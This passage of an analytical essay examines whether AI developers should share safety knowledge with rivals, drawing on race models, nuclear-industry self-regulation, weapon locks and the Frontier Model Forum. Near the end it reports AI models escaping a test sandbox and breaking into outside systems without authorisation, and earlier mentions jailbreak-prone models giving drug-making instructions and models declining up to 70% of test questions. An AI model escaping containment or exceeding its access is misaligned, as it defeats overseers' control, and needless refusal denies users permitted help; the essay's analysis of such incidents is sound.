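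There is better evidence that news of progress can prompt a response. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. It began work on all the unsolved ones that day, and its AI agents resolved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the effort to both the rumours and a jump in the performance of the company's own model. The rumours included no warning of danger, so the episode supports only the part of Ding's argument about progress.

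### What racers do when they know each other's capability

Ding's rival speeds up because it learns that it is behind but can still catch up. Other news about capability might slow a racer down by showing that it is safely ahead or hopelessly behind. Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations in their model, where the team with the highest capability minus safety wins and only the winner can cause a disaster. The table applies their formulas to two teams, where μ is the highest possible capability.

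| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Disaster is always least likely when the teams know nothing, not even their own capability. In the first row, each further piece of knowledge makes disaster more likely, but in the second row, learning about the rival makes the race safer than knowing only one's own position. Secrecy is therefore not always safer in this model.

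A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway. A reckless winner is therefore likely only when both teams are weak.

Once the teams know each other's capability, the leader sets its safety level at the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, or complete safety. If enmity is 0.5 and the gap is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The other team could win only by choosing a level below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff below 0.2. If it loses, it gets half of 0.4, or 0.2, so it lets the leader win. With the same enmity, the leader can be completely safe if the gap is 0.5 or more. If the gap is only 0.05, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%.

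Shared knowledge of capability therefore makes a race safer when the gap between teams is wide and more dangerous when it is narrow. As μ increases, the teams are less likely to be close in capability, but the chance that both are weak falls faster. At high μ, the race is therefore more dangerous when the teams know each other's capability.

### When small leads decide the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capability is usually safer than private knowledge. The difference comes from luck. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins, so two level teams can each turn probable defeat into certain victory by cutting a little more safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead let a state with score k₁ beat a state with score k₂ with probability

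e^(m × k₁)/(e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the result is a coin toss. As m grows, the result approaches the rule in the earlier model. When two states know that they are exactly level, each chooses a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), up to complete safety. The table uses an enmity of 0.9.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of disaster if the states know they are level |
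|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% |
| No luck at all | 100% | 100% |

Luck matters less when each state knows only its own capability, because a state that is unsure of its rival's capability already can't be certain that a small cut in safety will bring victory. Adding luck therefore makes states more careful mainly when capabilities are public. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

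One of the original results still holds when luck is added. A race in which the states know no one's capability, including their own, is never more dangerous than one in which each state knows only its own.

The missile race of the late 1950s is their example of the danger when a wide gap stays hidden. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Their example of the opposite danger is Sputnik, whose launch in October 1957 showed that the two countries were close. President Eisenhower then gave new priority to an American satellite programme that he had been content to let run late.

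These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. The Soviet Union was spreading false information, whereas states in the model cannot mislead each other. Reassuring news about a rival also does not always slow a race. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

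### What to share, with whom and when

A warning can leave out much of what a rival would like to know. Anthropic published technical details only for flaws developers had already fixed. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, which doesn't reveal the details but can later prove that the company knew them. This kept the flaws from attackers. The test scores were more useful to competitors than to anyone repairing a particular flaw, although they may have led defenders to hurry. Leaving out the scores would not have hidden Anthropic's progress completely, because the rival in Ding's model draws its conclusion from a warning that contains none.

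Choosing the audience is harder in practice than in the model, where defenders and rivals are separate. Google was a launch partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and it also develops competing AI models. A small audience also weakens defence. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that fifty companies, however well chosen, cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). An outside body could also receive findings from every laboratory in confidence. Ding suggests that it could compare them with the public warnings to see what laboratories hold back.

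Delaying publication of a flaw until defenders have fixed it protects the software's users, but the wait can be long. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the developers of open-source software and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

The effect also depends on the stage of the race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much a little extra effort would achieve. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain, and a small lead seemed worth more. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager tentatively conclude that openness about capabilities helps at least in the early, uncertain stages, and they caution against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

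A laboratory can often disclose its general progress early, but it can prove that a capability is dangerous only once it has that capability. Such warnings therefore tend to come late, when rivals are more likely to think that a small lead will decide the race. This strengthens the case for warning defenders first and in confidence, if enough of them can act on the warning.

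## What have real rivals done with safety knowledge?

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that a relief valve had also stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The operators there made the same mistake but noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

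After the accident, American nuclear operators set up a system for sharing such lessons, and it still runs today. Nuclear-armed states and AI developers have also shared safety knowledge, although they compete much harder than power plants do.

### Why one plant's accident cost every operator

The accident at Three Mile Island harmed companies that had no part in it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had other reactors of the same make shut down for changes and temporarily stopped licensing new plants. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes the years that followed as a period of more regulation and greater enforcement.

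Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor operator in the country must also help pay for an accident if the damage exceeds the responsible plant's insurance. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and believes it is why the industry reacted so quickly. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, describes the same predicament.

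Before the end of 1979, the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that they fund. Its staff still say they help newcomers partly because trouble at one plant hurts the others. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, Place says that a significant event at any plant "creates challenges for the entire industry".

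### How the plants share their mistakes

Operators report equipment failures and other events to INPO, which looks for patterns and sends the lessons to every member. In 1985, INPO analysed 180 reports of significant events from the previous two years and found 387 root causes, according to SAFTENG's *INPO Study showed 92% of all root causes were man-made*. Lessons about how people run a plant are often useful to other plants, even those with different reactors.

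When INPO sees a bad trend across the industry, it issues an event report with recommendations that become new standards. INPO's own chapter in the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) gives two examples, one from 2014 on engineering errors and a later one on reactor operations. According to the chapter, both reports reversed the trends they addressed.

INPO also sends a team to review each plant about every two years. A full review usually involves 18 to 25 specialists, who watch the operators handle simulated emergencies, compare the plant with the best in the industry and present their findings to the chief executive. Many of these specialists work for other operators. INPO has about 305 permanent employees, but it expected to borrow around 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025. The borrowed reviewers take what they learn about other companies'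 methods back to their own employers, so those companies learn from the review as well as the plant.

Between visits, INPO staff check each plant's data for signs of decline. They plot its performance against how well it is likely to sustain that performance, which indicates how much risk the plant poses to the rest of the industry. The weakest plants get a recovery plan and help from other operators.

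The public sees little of this, because INPO's board decides who may receive a plant's evaluation. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding said in an interview with Schmidt Sciences that industry bodies of this kind prefer secrecy because a plant with a poor safety record may refuse to submit its data if the public will see how it ranks. The plant may agree if only its peers will see. Ding thinks private shaming works better than public shaming in some high-risk industries. But secrecy also means outsiders have to take much of the industry's account on trust.

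Insurers and the NRC also give plants reason to heed INPO's private criticism. Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, and the NRC can close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO's repeated criticism had little effect until 1987, when the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's leaders that their management was to blame, and the top executives soon left.

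### Did sharing make American reactors safer?

American reactors have become safer by most measures the industry and its regulator track. INPO reports that unplanned and extended shutdowns are much rarer, that safety systems are more reliable and that far fewer plants fall into its lowest categories. In 2000, when the NRC introduced its current oversight system, about 75% of plants got the best rating on every indicator and inspection finding. NucNet, citing the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), reports that performance has improved since.

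It is much harder to say how much of this INPO achieved, because stricter rules arrived at the same time and every American operator joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. Rees calls the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits INPO along with the utilities' safety culture, a strong regulator and rules that concentrate on the most serious risks. The Nation gives more credit to activists who learned enough engineering to challenge the plants, and to the stricter regulation after 1979.

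An operator can also have the right knowledge and not use it. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where a valve had stuck in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining. The NRC had warned all operators about this kind of corrosion in 1988. The plant's owner had also persuaded the NRC to let the reactor run for several weeks past the date the NRC wanted it inspected.

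Safety and output sometimes conflict, but in a power plant they often go together. An unplanned shutdown is a sign of trouble and stops the plant from selling electricity, so a method that prevents shutdowns pays for itself.

Operators also gave up little by helping each other. In 1979, most American reactors belonged to utilities with a local monopoly, so a utility in Ohio lost no customers when a plant in Pennsylvania improved. Under the break-even rule for sharing, the less a giver gains from winning, the larger the drop in its chance of winning it can accept. Suppose that a method halves a rival's 1% risk of causing a disaster, that each side loses 20 in a disaster, and that the two start with equal chances of winning. If the prize is worth 10, sharing benefits the giver only if it lowers the giver's chance of winning by less than about 1.3 percentage points. If the prize is worth 1,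 the limit is about 10 points.

Competition increased from the late 1990s, as utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sell power in wholesale markets. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety did not get worse after these sales and improved on some measures. This suggests that moderate competition need not undo the system, though no plant was racing for a prize that only one could win.

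### Locks for a rival's nuclear weapons

Nuclear-armed states are much fiercer rivals than power companies, but in the 1960s the United States described its early permissive action links (coded locks on nuclear weapons) to the Soviet Union.

Later American governments were less willing to share. In the 1990s, the United States declined to share the technology with China. After the attacks of September 2001, it worried that extremists might get hold of Pakistan's weapons. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million on helping Pakistan protect them, including equipment and training, but had decided against sharing the locks.

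In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that such decisions depend on the complexity of the technology as well as on politics. Competent engineers could design an early lock from a general description. Modern locks are harder to explain because engineers build them deep into the warhead so that a thief cannot bypass them. A country teaching a rival to install one would have to discuss how warheads work, and might reveal details of its own warheads. The rival would also have to reveal something about its design for the advice to fit. Ding concludes that help with complex devices depends on close contact between scientists who have learned to trust each other.

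According to *The New York Times*, Pakistani officials also distrusted American locks, suspecting they might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable their weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a legal obstacle too, since it limits what nuclear-armed members may do to help other countries' weapons programmes.

The United States found it easier to help Russia secure and transport its warheads than to help with the warheads themselves. In the 1990s, it paid for better fences and sensors at Russian storage sites and for safer railway wagons to carry weapons. This equipment reduced the risk of theft without requiring either side to explain its weapon designs. Similarly, AI developers could tell each other how to protect a model from thieves without revealing how they trained it.

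The effect of the sharing is uncertain. The Soviet Union put locks on its weapons, but its leaders had their own reasons to keep officers from controlling them. Pakistan has said it developed its own locks. In both cases, the most useful thing to share may have been the idea of using locks.

The locks did not end the arms race. The Soviet stockpile grew from a few thousand warheads in the early 1960s to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. Many other causes drove that growth, so we can't conclude from it that safer weapons made the Soviet Union bolder. Sharing safety knowledge could still make a rival bolder, however. A government that keeps its warheads apart from its missiles for fear of theft or misuse might join them once it has a reliable lock, which would leave less time to correct a mistake in a crisis.

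### Rivals testing each other's AI models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's AI models. They published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic wanted it to help establish best practices for such tests.

Both companies found weaknesses in each other's models. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at keeping a secret password from users, but worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but made up more facts. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint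 alignment tests* (2025) reports that three of OpenAI's models helped with misuse more readily than o3 did, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

The companies gave each other only limited access. Each relaxed some of the safeguards around its models because they would have interfered with the tests, but the public could already use these models. The exercise therefore could not stop a dangerous model before its release. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

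Commercial rivalry is another likely reason. On 1 August, less than four weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI's engineers were using its coding tool to test GPT-5, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service. OpenAI replied that it used the access for standard comparisons and to improve safety. The two companies could easily disagree, because the same kind of access lets a developer learn about both a rival's abilities and its faults.

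There is little sign that the tests changed what either company did. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on. It valued the outside confirmation of its own results and the unfamiliar scenarios, such as tests of when a model would report wrongdoing. Its list of lessons includes no change to a model or a release date. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less prone to flattery and harder to misuse than earlier models, but it had launched GPT-5 before the results came out, and it credited part of the improvement to one of its own training methods.

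### A private channel between competitors

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, runs a more regular exchange. Meserole (2026), its director, told Congress in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary arrangement that all the members signed after working with their lawyers for a year on its scope.

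Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* dates the agreement to March 2025 and lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting training data
- threats, such as attempts to break into a model or manipulate it
- "capabilities of concern", such as abilities that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack

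Members of the Frontier Model Forum have a selfish reason to share security flaws and jailbreaks. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a company that hears about it from a competitor can fix its own model before anyone exploits it, and the competitor gives away little of commercial value. The forum's *Progress Update* confirms that members have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It says this helped them make their models safer, but gives no measure of the improvement.

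The third kind of information, alarming new capabilities, is more sensitive because the Forum's members are one another's rivals. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, a confidential channel works because it reaches defenders without reaching the rival. The Forum's confidentiality keeps dangerous details from attackers, but a member that reports a new capability still tells its closest competitors how far it has progressed. This gives companies a reason to report jailbreaks promptly and new capabilities late.

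The Forum has also helped its members against competitors outside it. *Frontier Model Forum*, an online article, relays a Bloomberg report that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing ways to detect Chinese developers copying their models. This sharing may keep capable models from careless developers, but it also protects the three companies' lead. It shows that competitors can exchange sensitive information quickly when they all stand to lose customers, and is weaker evidence that they would do so to prevent an accident.

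In May 2026, more than a year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still asking for clearer rules and legal protections to encourage responsible sharing. AI developers have nothing like INPO's regular visits by competitors' staff, and no insurer or regulator requires them to belong to the Forum.

### What did slow the developers?

AI companies slowed down somewhat in the summer of 2026, after a series of accidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both companies were releasing models to selected partners first and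 slowing some releases, and that OpenAI had paused some work, though neither company had stopped entirely.

This is better evidence of a change in speed than anything that followed the cross-tests or the Forum's agreement. The simplest explanation for the change is the companies' own accidents. News of competitors' accidents may also have contributed, since every major laboratory reported an incident and each could see that its problems were not unusual. Nuclear operators also began to share safety knowledge in earnest only after a serious accident, and Ding notes that operators around the world founded a similar association after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

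Governments and companies have since tried to make such reports routine. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreeing to alert one another to serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they also agreed to outside testing "where appropriate", but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it. The United States and China did not, nor did Google and Meta, although both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

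The Paris Call is less than a month old, so it is too early to expect results. Much will depend on whether companies report incidents that embarrass them. Ding describes two ways of getting people in aviation to report their mistakes. The United States protects those who report. In China, people feared punishment for reporting, so the authorities punished silence more severely. Both countries ended up with thorough reporting. A promise to report relies on goodwill if it comes with neither protection nor penalties.

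### Is it legal for competitors to cooperate on safety?

Under American antitrust law, courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Felstead expects most safety collaborations to survive this test, but a joint pause, which limits output, is a harder case.

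Existing law offers partial protection from antitrust claims. A statute on joint research requires courts to weigh the benefits of a qualifying project, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But it excludes agreements to limit output. A 2015 law exempts competitors that exchange information about cyberattacks. Much of what the Forum's members share resembles this information, but it is uncertain how far the law covers other research on AI safety. In December 2024, the government withdrew its guidelines on which collaborations it considered legally safe.

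In September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies spoke in favour of slowing down. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

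The suit concerns the companies' speed, not their sharing of test results or incident reports, but it could still discourage that sharing. A company's lawyers might advise it to avoid any meeting with competitors that touches on release plans, and those plans are hard to leave out of a discussion about a dangerous new model.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the experts who answered its question opposed a formal antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. An exemption could protect an ordinary cartel that called itself a safety project. Guidance carries less of that risk, and Felstead points out that the Department of Justice can already review a specific proposal in advance. But guidance does not bind the courts, so it would not stop customers from suing.

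INPO shows how much competitors can do for safety without agreeing to limit output. It sets standards, collects reports of failures and sends one company's engineers to inspect another's plant, but it does not decide how much electricity anyone may sell. An AI body that did the same would run less legal risk than a joint pause. However, engineers who visited a rival's AI laboratory might see its most valuable secrets, whereas those who visit a rival's power station see little that could help them win its customers. The most useful safety advice may require the most sensitive access, as with the locks on nuclear weapons. Companies could give that access to inspectors who don't work for a competitor, such as the outside auditors they accepted under the White House Accord.
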